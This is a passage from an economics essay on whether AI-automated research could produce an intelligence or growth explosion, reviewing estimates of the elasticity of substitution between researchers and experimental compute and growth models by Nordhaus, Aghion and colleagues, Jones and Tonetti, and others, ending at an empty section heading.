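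The adjusted-price estimate of 0.89 is the only raw-compute estimate below one, although Whitfill and Wu describe it as qualitatively similar to the others. It matches a calculation in which software efficiency doubles every eight months and makes compute cheaper at the same rate, which is roughly the right price adjustment for counting experiments at a fixed capability. But the calculation doesn't adjust the quantity of compute. Software that halves the cost of an experiment also doubles the number of experiments a given chip can run, so the quantity on the left side of the regression needs the same adjustment.

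Assuming steady trends, the two published coefficients, 2.58 and 0.89, imply a σ of roughly 1.5 when both sides are adjusted. A consistent adjustment of this kind moves the estimate toward one but cannot move it past that point. The value of σ matters least under the fixed-capability count, where the condition for an explosion is the same for every σ.

### Other weaknesses in the data

The one-to-three ratio of research to training compute probably misdescribes how OpenAI used its chips. Epoch AI separated OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 from the experimental runs that prepared for them, and put the final runs at roughly $500 million of the $5 billion in research and development compute. By that accounting, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on other research as on final training runs, so much of what its own figures call training was presumably experimental.

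A wrong ratio does no harm if it is wrong by the same factor every year, since the constant absorbs that factor. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed, because they in effect assume that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. Their use of headcount similarly requires research staff to be a constant share of employees. I doubt that share stayed constant at OpenAI, which went from a small nonprofit laboratory to a company with a mass-market product during the sample period.

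Causation may also run in more than one direction, a problem called simultaneity. If researchers become better at using compute, their wages may rise and their employers may give them more chips, and this would appear as substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu try to address this by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that should affect compute per employee only through what the laboratory has to pay. The results hardly change, but an instrument cannot correct for a wrongly defined input. Local wages also predict relative prices much less well in the near-frontier regression, where the test statistic for the instrument's strength is 9.9, just under the customary minimum of 10, compared with 125 for raw compute.

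Finally, standard errors that allow for correlation within each laboratory tend to be too small when there are only four laboratories. Even with these standard errors, the raw-compute estimate of 1.49 from 2020 onward is less than one standard error from one. Therefore, even the raw-compute data do not show whether thinking and experiments are substitutes or complements in the years closest to the situation forecasters care about.

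### Whether research needs near-frontier experiments

Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are essential. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from runs that use a shrinking fraction of the laboratory's compute. Second, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Forethought argues that if such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not.

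The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite fit this account. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, compared with about 3.3-fold for the total capacity of AI chips, though the second estimate covers a more recent period. But the world total may be the wrong measure. In the discussion under Forethought's article, one reader pointed out that a laboratory whose model budget rises from $1 million to $100 million can still spend half of the larger sum on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the full size, so experiments have not become scarcer within that laboratory. Forethought replied, though not confidently, that OpenAI's biggest runs in 2015 took far less than a tenth of its compute and that this is no longer true.

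More thinkers could also have made up for fewer experiments, even if the two are complements. If the number of near-frontier experiments had halved over the decade while effective labor rose tenfold, research effort would still have risen by 46 percent at σ = 0.71 with equal starting weights, but would have halved at σ = 0. So Forethought's historical point is strong evidence against the near-zero elasticity in Whitfill and Wu's regression, but much weaker evidence against ordinary complements.

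The measured progress may not have come from experiments. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a handful of changes that help more when a laboratory trains with more compute. In that case, algorithms could appear to keep improving even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, because training runs were growing. Past progress would then be little guide to what happens when compute stops growing.

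Scale dependence is also the best reason to think researchers need large experiments. Epoch AI reports that some compute-dependent improvements gave minimal benefit or hurt performance in its small-scale tests. At large scale, however, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times. A laboratory that tested only small models would have discarded some of its best ideas. Whitfill and Wu mention the reverse problem, that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4.

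The frontier moves every year, and I think the useful size for an experiment rises with it, but less than proportionally. In the takeoff model, this means that x rises over time. If researchers could learn about next year's AI model only from experiments near the size of this year's largest run, most past research would be worthless for future systems, yet laboratories still use transformers.

In the same discussion, a critic observed that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labor by three or four at most. With σ well below one and raw compute as the input, such uneven growth should have made one of the two almost useless. Forethought found this fairly compelling against the raw-compute version but conceded that it was less so against the near-frontier one, because the number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less. It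 guessed that effective labor, after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work, grew about tenfold in a decade. At σ = 0.71 and with equal starting weights, labor's share in research effort would then have fallen from 0.5 to 0.28. Experiments would have become a tighter constraint, but another researcher would still be useful, which Forethought considers roughly realistic.

Counting only near-frontier experiments also raises the estimate of r, which the discussion did not mention. If near-frontier experiments stayed constant and effective labor rose tenfold over a decade, research effort rose only about 2.4-fold. Software efficiency that triples every year improves by a factor of about 59,000 in the same period. For so little extra effort to sustain so much progress, r would have to be around 12, far above the published estimates, which count inputs differently. With r = 12,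 the share test from the previous section gives continued acceleration until cognitive labor has grown roughly another 40-fold, whereas with r = 3 and the same shares, acceleration would never start. So a skeptic who adopts this definition to argue for a strong bottleneck can't keep the old estimate of r, and with the higher estimate the bottleneck still ends the acceleration, but considerably later.

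Forethought regards a thought experiment as the strongest objection to the near-frontier version. In it, a company has OpenAI's chips, but its researchers think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's, and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If experiments and thinking are strong complements, this company already has more compute than its staff can use, and more chips would be worth almost nothing to it. Forethought doubts this because the slow researchers could automate a search over many designs or run every test at full scale. But it admits that a defender of the near-frontier version could accept that the extra chips have so little value.

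### Evidence from 2026

Later work has made the question more precise but has not produced a better estimate. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cited only the 2025 regressions as evidence on how easily labor replaces experimental compute, and called them inconclusive. They also said it was unresolved whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute, which is the same disagreement about near-frontier experiments.

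Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been faster at frontier scale, about 2.5-fold a year, than at small scale, about 1.5-fold. They illustrate a possible implication with an extreme case in which capabilities equal min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capabilities only until A reaches T, after which capabilities stay at T². A laboratory at that point could run as many experiments as it wanted and still need more training compute to produce a more capable model. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because their employers kept scaling up, and might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

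Tadepalli's October model leaves out experimental compute and counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli states that the model does not cover cases in which experimental compute prevents an explosion. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, under the assumption that experiments keep up.

The best evidence would come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, perhaps with AI labor in place of human labor to save money. A cheaper option would be for laboratories to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

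The managers' three answers would in principle identify λ, γ and σ. But doubling the number of researchers has nearly the same effect at σ = 0.71 as at σ = 1.25, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell the two apart. A tenfold increase would make the two values much easier to distinguish. The experiment would also have to control the size of the models under study, because a team that receives ten times the compute to work on a model ten times as large can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

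## Growth-theory conditions for a singularity

A laboratory that improves its software on a fixed stock of chips is a special case. Over several years, better technology also raises output, and people can spend part of that output on more chips, laboratories and factories. Growth economists have studied economies that accumulate inputs like this since the 1950s. One of their early questions was whether saving alone could sustain growth.

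### Capital, labor and saving

Let K now stand for an economy's whole stock of capital, from machines and buildings to chips and laboratories, and let N be the number of human workers. Output is

Y = B·[a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with K and N scaled so that both start at one. B is then the starting ratio of output to capital, and a is capital's starting share of income. If people invest a share v of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate v·Y/K − δ.

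Suppose that technology and N never change. With σ at or below one, output per unit of capital falls toward zero as capital piles up, and growth stops once new investment only replaces worn-out machines. With σ above one, Y/K never falls below B·a^(1/ρ). Saving alone then sustains growth forever if

v·B·a^(1/ρ) > δ

An elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) above one is necessary but not sufficient for capital accumulation alone to sustain growth. Suppose capital's share of income is 0.4, depreciation is 5 percent a year and the capital stock is worth three years of output. People would then have to invest 37.5 percent of output if capital and labor were perfect substitutes, and 94 percent if σ were 2. Below about σ = 1.9, no saving rate would be high enough.

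This threshold disappears if capital keeps improving. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) divides inputs into labor and "information capital", whose productivity rises at a constant rate h. With σ above one, capital's share of income approaches one and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. At σ = 1, output per worker settles at a growth rate of αh/(1 − α), where α is capital's constant share, or 6.7 percent a year if α = 0.4 and h is 10 percent. With σ below one, capital's share goes to zero and output per worker eventually stops growing, however fast computers improve.

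Nordhaus simulated this economy with σ = 1.25, h at 10 percent and a constant workforce. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 percent a year, even though nearly all income goes to capital. Nordhaus calls this a Singularity, but output in his model is finite at every date, so it is a Type I growth explosion.

### Four routes to a singularity

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extend the analysis to an economy in which machines also do research. In their task model, output requires many tasks, each done by either people or machines, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They treat σ below one as the natural case. If σ were above one in research, human researchers would not be necessary, and ordinary capital accumulation could make growth explode without any AI.

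The table lists their four examples. It replaces some of their letters, because they use σ for an exponent on technology.

| Route | Equation | Condition | Does it need σ ≥ 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do all goods production | Y = A·K | A keeps growing | No |
| Machines do all research | dA/dt = K·A^φ | φ > 0 | No |
| Machines do part of both | Y = A^η·K^α·N^(1−α) and dA/dt = K^b·S^λ·A^φ | [η/(1 − α)]·[b/(1 − φ)] > 1 | Yes |
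| Superintelligence | dC/dt = C^(1+ω) | ω > 0 | Not for intelligence, but possibly for output |

When machines do all goods production, output is proportional to capital and grows at the rate g + vA − δ, where g is the growth rate of technology. Output growth speeds up as A rises, which makes this another Type I explosion. The explosion could begin slowly. Suppose technology grows at 2 percent a year, people invest 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and capital is initially worth three years of output. Output would then grow at about 5 percent a year at first and 14 percent after 35 years.

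Automating all research has a stronger effect. Better technology raises output, part of the output becomes capital, and the capital produces more technology. Aghion and colleagues show that A becomes infinite in finite time if φ is positive, which is equivalent to r > 1 because their equation has λ = 1. At φ = 0 growth is only exponential, and below zero it slows down. The estimate for the US economy is far below zero, at −2.1. Aghion and colleagues add that AI might overcome one cause of a low φ, the time it takes a human to learn everything already known. But if φ is low because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, AI would also have only harder ones left to make.

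The third route assumes σ = 1 between tasks. The exponents α and b are the shares of production and research tasks that machines do, and S is a constant number of human researchers. A one percent rise in technology eventually raises the capital stock by η/(1 − α) percent, because some of the extra output is invested in capital that produces still more output. One percent more capital eventually raises technology by b/(1 − φ) percent. If the product of these two effects is above one, each round of the loop is larger than the last and A becomes infinite in finite time. With half of the tasks automated in each sector and φ = 0.5, this requires η > 0.5. If σ were below one, the tasks that people still do would limit growth and prevent an explosion.

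In an annotated copy of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones marks a step in the proof of this condition as wrong. He credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, so the condition still holds.

In the superintelligence example, C is the productivity of cognitive tasks. Its equation contains no experimental input at all, which is why σ plays no part in the intelligence explosion. Whether output explodes too is a separate matter. It does if σ between cognitive and physical tasks is at least one. If σ is below one, physical productivity, P, also has to explode, and Aghion and colleagues suggest that it would if

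dP/dt = C^κ·F(K, N)

with any positive κ. That is too generous. Cognitive productivity becomes infinite at a definite date, but P has risen only by a finite amount by then unless κ is at least as large as ω. For example, let C start at one, with ω = 1, κ = 0.5 and F constant at one. C becomes infinite after one unit of time, during which P gains only two units. A superintelligence could therefore arrive in this model and leave output finite, even though it helps with physical research.

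Aghion and colleagues also discuss limits that would apply even if AI could do every task. Computing speed has increased by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. When σ is below one, the tasks that are essential and hard to improve determine growth. Automation could also weaken the incentive to innovate. If AI did the first step of each innovation instantly but people had to do the second, a new product would become obsolete almost at once. Nobody would then profit from the human step, and innovation could dwindle.

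### When the supply of experiments grows

Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is below one, the scarcer research input limits the rate of progress. In their model, human researchers are scarce and capital is plentiful. AI could reverse this by making cognitive labor plentiful while experiments remain scarce.

Write X for the experimental input, and suppose it grows at a constant rate g while cognitive labor, L, grows faster. AI researchers meet this condition if the chips that run them multiply as fast as experiments, because better software increases their number further. With σ below one, research effort approaches γ^(1/ρ)·X, and the growth rate of technology becomes

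θ·γ^(λ/ρ)·X^λ·A^(φ−1)

This is constant when X^λ grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which requires technology to grow at the rate

λg/(1 − φ) = r·g

If φ is below one, technology's growth converges to this rate from any starting point, because the expression above rises when A grows more slowly than r·g and falls when A grows faster.

Progress therefore depends on growth in experiments, but it can still be fast. If experiments grow 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the total capacity of AI chips, and r is 1.2, technology improves 4.2-fold a year. If laboratories in a field instead expand by 3 percent a year and r is 0.32, the estimate for the US economy, technology improves by about 1 percent a year.

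As long as σ is below one, σ and γ affect how far unlimited thinking brings progress forward, but not the long-run growth rate. Research effort rises once, by a factor of γ^(1/ρ) (the ceiling), relative to a path on which thinkers and experiments grow together. This puts technology ln(γ^(1/ρ))/g years ahead of that path. With σ = 0.71 and γ = 0.5, the ceiling is 5.7, and the lead is 17 months for the AI example and 59 years for the slow field.

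The slow field gains more time because 59 years is how long its experiments would have taken to grow 5.7-fold on their own. The gain would not arrive all at once. If unlimited cognitive labor became available tomorrow and λ = 1, the field would be about 27 years ahead of its old path after a decade. An economy could thus have no singularity and still see a generation of medical progress in ten years. (At σ = 1, growth would follow a weighted average of the two inputs' growth rates, and above one it would follow the faster input.)

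### When output pays for experiments

So far the growth rate g has come from outside the model. But experiments cost money, and a richer economy can afford more of them. Suppose workers produce output Y = A·N and a share v of it goes to the experimental input:

dX/dt = v·A·N − δX

If cognitive labor is plentiful and σ is below one, research effort is still proportional to X. But here, one percent more technology raises output by one percent and eventually raises the number of experiments by one percent too. Technology then rises by a further r percent, so growth explodes if r > 1.

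This is the same condition as for a software-only explosion with σ above one. Experiments still limit research effort at every moment, but their number now rises with technology. In the previous section, better software reduced the compute each experiment needed. Here the result holds even without that reduction, because the economy buys more experiments.

Output usually depends on capital too, and technology in one field may do little for the rest of the economy. Let Y = A^q·K^α·N^(1−α), where q is the percentage rise in output from one percent better technology. If the experimental input grows in proportion to all capital, the condition becomes

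r > (1 − α)/q

With α = 0.4 and q = 1, r has to exceed 0.6. The whole-economy estimate of r, 0.32, would be enough only if α were above 0.68. If AI software raises output less than proportionally, with q = 0.3, r has to exceed 2, more than any central estimate in Tadepalli's list. If machines did all goods production, α would be one and any positive r would produce a singularity.

Much therefore depends on q, which need not be constant. If thinking and physical work are complements in goods production as well, better AI software raises output less and less, and q falls toward zero. The loop also takes longer than a software loop because it requires building factories and laboratories. Faster economic growth may not help an AI laboratory much in the year after it automates its research, but it could help a great deal over the following twenty years.

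### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus examined whether the US economy was already on an accelerating path. He considers the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs (labor, energy and materials) decisive.

He first considers substitution among the goods people buy. If demand is elastic, spending moves toward the goods whose production improves fastest, but aggregate growth can then rise only to the growth rate of the fastest sector, so this cannot produce a Singularity. In US consumption data from 1929 to 2012, however, goods whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending. These shifts slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

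On the production side, where elastic substitution could produce a Singularity, he ran six tests.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor above one | Close to one, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
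| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall overall, with modest rises for information capital | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, though computers' share fell recently | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

The evidence pointed to an elasticity above one between information capital and other inputs, although for equipment it may have been below one since 2000. This elasticity is closer to the one his theory needs than the capital-labor elasticity in the table.

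Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends into the future. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. At its recent rate of increase, the US share would reach that level around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share of the capital stock. He concluded that the Singularity was not near.

The blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, a response to Nordhaus's first draft, counted four of the six predictions as rejected. The final version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the final version, asked whether such tests are a good way to judge forecasts of AI timelines.

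These tests are a poor way to judge forecasts about AI research. An explosion inside a few laboratories could end before it visibly affected national productivity or capital's share of income. The data also end around 2015, when AI did almost no research. And projecting the capital share in a straight line rules out by assumption the acceleration that the tests are supposed to detect. The tests provide good evidence that seven decades of rapidly improving computers had not set off an explosion in the wider economy. They provide much less evidence about a technology that can take over tasks computers could not do, because such a technology could change σ.

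### Thinking and physical action

Two more recent models build that possibility in. Both separate thinking from physical action, whereas the older models separate capital from labor.

*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) defines hardware as everything that performs physical action, including human muscles, machines and computer chips. It defines software as everything that supplies instructions, which covers human cognitive work and computer programs. Production and research both need hardware and software.

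They set the elasticity between hardware and software at 0.83, and the elasticity between human cognitive work and digital software at 0.36. They had no earlier estimates, so they calibrated both values so that the model roughly reproduces US growth, labor's share of income and the wage premium for cognitive work between 1968 and 2019. With an alternative measure of how jobs changed over time, the first value stayed at 0.83 and the second rose to 0.39. Other combinations might fit the same few averages.

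Growth changes course when the elasticity of substitution between human cognitive work and digital software rises above one, which Growiec and colleagues expect to happen once AI can do every essential cognitive task. Below one, human thinking limits growth, which either stays near 2 to 3 percent a year or declines, depending on how much old knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. Above one, AI can replace human thinkers and is copied onto all available chips, so software becomes plentiful and growth follows the accumulation of computing hardware.

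The elasticity of substitution between hardware and software stays below one in all their scenarios, because they regard physical action as indispensable. They still expect growth to rise about tenfold, to 20 to 30 percent a year, the rate at which computing capacity has grown. Growth would become explosive only if hardware productivity also kept rising without limit, which they rule out on thermodynamic grounds, or if a radically better kind of hardware replaced today's chips, in which case the explosive growth would be temporary.

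The 20 to 30 percent figure is an extrapolation of Moore's Law. Their production function can give very different numbers, and when hardware accumulates, these can depend heavily on σ even if σ is below one. Suppose again that capital is worth three years of output, that people invest 25 percent of output in hardware, and that 5 percent of the hardware wears out each year. With unlimited software and their other calibrated values, output would eventually grow 15-fold a year at an elasticity of 0.83, but only about 11 percent a year at 0.6, a common estimate for capital and labor. (This is an original calculation.)

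Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use a similar division but reach a much more cautious conclusion. They combine a physical sector with an intelligence sector, which covers all work that people can do remotely. They set the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors at 0.6, based on estimates for capital and labor in US manufacturing. They use these estimates because they consider capital similar to physical input and labor similar to intelligence. With physical input fixed, additional AI raises output only up to a ceiling, which they call intelligence saturation.

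In two runs of the model, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years. With an elasticity of 0.6 and AI capital doubling every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. With an elasticity of 1.33 and AI capital doubling every two years, wages fall before automation is complete, because AI can also replace what physical workers produce. Afterward, they rise without limit. Raising the elasticity above one therefore removes the ceiling on output and wages but makes the transition worse for workers.

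As evidence for saturation, Kording and Marinescu point out that information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth, even at its peak. They also cite a 2024 survey in which generative AI saved US workers an average of 1.4 percent of their time. Both facts are as consistent with slow adoption as with a low elasticity, and the survey predates AI that can do a full day's work on its own.

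A ceiling on output can still be high. With Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, unlimited AI would raise output to about 18 times its level before any automation. This is also an original calculation, and it depends heavily on the weight of the physical sector, which they chose for illustration. An 18-fold increase over a few decades would be far faster than any growth in economic history.

The two models differ mostly in their assumptions about physical work. Both set the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical action below one. But Growiec and colleagues let machines accumulate and treat them as perfect substitutes for human physical labor, so the physical input can grow without limit. Kording and Marinescu keep physical capital fixed in their main runs and set its elasticity of substitution with physical labor at 0.6. With that elasticity, even unlimited physical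 capital would raise their ceiling only from 18 to about 90 times the starting level, because human physical labor would become the bottleneck.

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on robots. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. The price of AI has fallen far faster. But a robot's price is a poor measure of which tasks it can do, and better AI software could expand that range without lowering the robot's price.

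## What partial automation does when research tasks are complements

AI may take over research task by task, and it may write code and analyze results well before it can pick a promising research direction. The models so far mostly treat thinking as one input that becomes plentiful all at once. Task models can describe this gradual automation, with σ now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. When σ is below one, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, but AI keeps taking over more of them, and whether progress explodes depends on how fast it does so.

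### How the ceiling rises

Let u be the share of tasks that still need people, and suppose AI labor is unlimited on all the others. If the tasks are equally important and L is the number of human researchers, research effort can be at most

L·(1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli derives this bound for AI research. The bound rises as u falls, for two reasons. The same researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which puts 1/u times as many people on each. There are also fewer scarce tasks, which multiplies the bound by a further (1/u)^(σ/(1−σ)). The table gives the bound as a multiple of what the researchers could do without AI.

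| Tasks that still need people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 49 million |

Even at σ = 0, where more of one task cannot make up for any shortage of another, the bound grows without limit as u approaches zero. A σ below one is therefore compatible with an explosion, provided u keeps falling. If 5 percent of tasks needed people forever, the bound at σ = 0.3 would stay at 72.

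How fast must u fall? Suppose that each one percent improvement in technology removes μ percent of the remaining human-only tasks. Research effort can then grow as A^(μ/(1−σ)), and putting this into the idea production function gives the condition

μ·r > 1 − σ

With r = 1.2, each doubling of technology has to automate at least 44 percent of the remaining human-only tasks if σ is 0, 33 percent if σ is 0.3, and 20 percent if σ is 0.61. A lower σ therefore raises the required share, but doesn't make it impossible to reach.

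### Infinite productivity on some tasks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole US economy as a set of tasks and calls the tasks that hold back the others weak links. It sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, which makes the tasks complements. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

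They begin with an extreme case. If some tasks account for a share s of all costs, and machines become infinitely productive at them, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This expression is the same as the one for the ceiling on research effort from unlimited cognitive labor, except that 1 − s replaces the weight γ. Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, which they estimate at about 2 percent of GDP, and to cognitive work worth a third of GDP. The last row of the table extends their results to a higher σ.

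| σ | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |

(The paper reports 1.18 for a third of GDP at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 1.19.) At σ = 0.5, the percentage gain from a small set of tasks is about equal to their cost share. At σ = 1, the gain is infinite however small the share, which Jones and Tonetti take as a reason to think σ must be below one.

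That argument is weaker than it looks, because nothing becomes infinitely productive. At σ = 1, a millionfold increase in software output would raise GDP by only 32 percent, which is not absurd.

The formula also holds all other inputs constant, so workers whose tasks are automated contribute nothing afterward. In the example, cognitive work accounts for half of all labor income. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 percent instead of 19 percent. This is an original calculation. The dynamic version of the model does let workers move between tasks.

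Because the formula uses cost shares, it is easy to apply to a laboratory. According to Charles Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) also focuses on cost shares, and suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development.

When research tasks are complements, automating every researcher can have little effect on the pace of progress. At σ = 0.3, infinite thinking raises research effort by 41 percent if thinking makes up 55 percent of research spending and experiments 45 percent, and by 19 percent if experiments make up 67 percent. But Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 for tasks across the whole economy, and Tadepalli says nobody has estimated σ for the tasks within AI research.

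### Slow acceleration in the US economy

Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. In their account, the main benefit of automating a task comes after the switch. At the moment of switching, the machine and the worker cost the same, so the firm gains nothing. After that, productivity at the task grows faster because machines improve faster than people do. Across the industries they studied, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's.

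If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at tasks already automated, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth through 2023. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the pair's February webinar, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The work is preliminary, and the estimated share depends on how much of a machine's later improvement counts as automation.

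The historical result also relies heavily on a language model's estimates. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list each sector's essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated them at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, the estimated gap between machines' and people's productivity growth would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

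To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas raise machines' productivity much more than people's. Research uses a fixed share of the economy's output, so the same process automates production and research. They set λ at 1 and φ at −2, and calibrate the model separately to the private business sector and the computer industry.

| | Past automation | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
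| Machines' lead in annual productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Initial growth | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the calibration to past automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. In the calibration to the computer industry, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

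Each calibration has three versions. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at those tasks. In the baseline, the share of tasks that need people approaches zero but never reaches it. In the calibration to past automation, the three paths are almost identical for about 75 years, so we could learn very little from this century's growth data about which path the economy was on.

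In the baseline, the outcome depends on Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into further output through research, automation and investment. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, but if Φ is below one, growth in income per person settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With Φ = 0.95 and n = 1 percent, income per person eventually grows by 19 percent a year, but the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate.

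Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that shows what σ does:

Φ ≈ [people's productivity growth + x/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. For past automation, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or just under one. It would exceed one for any σ greater than about 0.32, and would reach 1.3 at σ = 0.5. The calibration to past automation therefore only narrowly avoids an explosion, and a very small increase in σ would change its long-run outcome.

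The date of an explosion is much less sensitive to σ. A rough formula in the paper gives the time until the explosion as 1/[(Φ − 1)g] years, where g is the initial growth rate. With Φ = 1.3 and growth of 2 percent, that is about 170 years. For the computer industry, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation gives about 40 because the last weak links take time to automate. Going from past automation to the computer industry brings the explosion forward far more than any plausible change in σ.

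The numbers have changed between drafts. Jones's (2026) slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show growth rising to 13 percent in the fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor's blog post about the revised paper, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), says growth reaches that rate in 2040 and reports a σ of 0.2. Lowering σ alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have revised other parameters too.

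### Objections to the weak-link calibration

Critics mostly accept that tasks are complements but dispute how slowly the weak links disappear in the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has only one stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, a task that holds back the whole economy is expensive, and companies have a strong incentive to direct research at it. In the notation above, directed research would raise μ, the rate at which better technology removes human tasks.

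Coey also objects that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. In the model, ideas raise output, and output funds more research of every kind, so AI research cannot advance faster than the rest of the economy. This makes the simulation a poor test of a software intelligence explosion. It could still be a good guide to what happens after one, when software is plentiful and most physical work still needs people.

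Another suggestion is to add digital workers, which companies could build up through investment. They would help with every task AI can learn, but the tasks it can't learn would still hold the economy back.

Coey also points out that Jones and Tonetti assume either a machine or a person does each task alone, so better AI never makes a person more productive at a task that remains human. But a nurse with an AI assistant may well get better at nursing. Jones and Tonetti relied on introspection to choose their figure of 0.5 percent a year for human improvement. If it were 1 percent, their approximation would give Φ = 1.14 for past automation, enough for an eventual explosion.

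Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. Jones and Tonetti's calibration to the computer industry already partly answers the complaint that their data predate modern AI, because it applies the fastest automation on record to the whole economy. But even at that rate, automation takes over only 4 percent of human tasks a year.

Bayesian Investor expects faster automation than Jones and Tonetti do. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may need people for several decades, including caring for a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because AI learning now transfers between tasks and general-purpose robots mostly need ordinary hardware engineering.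 On this view, growth reaches at least 30 percent by 2040. The disagreement would then be mostly about when robots arrive, and very little about economics.

One argument for the slower date, from Jones's May slides, is that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the 2005 contest held by DARPA, a US defense research agency. One slow technology is limited evidence about a more general one, but it shows how long the last few percent of a task can take. In the abstract of an essay with the same title as his talk, Jones adds that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test, and that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

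Bayesian Investor also claims that σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the bottleneck. That is true if everything else can grow as fast as AI, but in the same post he expects other limits, such as energy, to restrict growth after 2030. How severely energy limits a robot economy depends on how well other inputs can replace it, which is again an elasticity of substitution. Experiments could limit research in the same way.

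### Feedback between research fields

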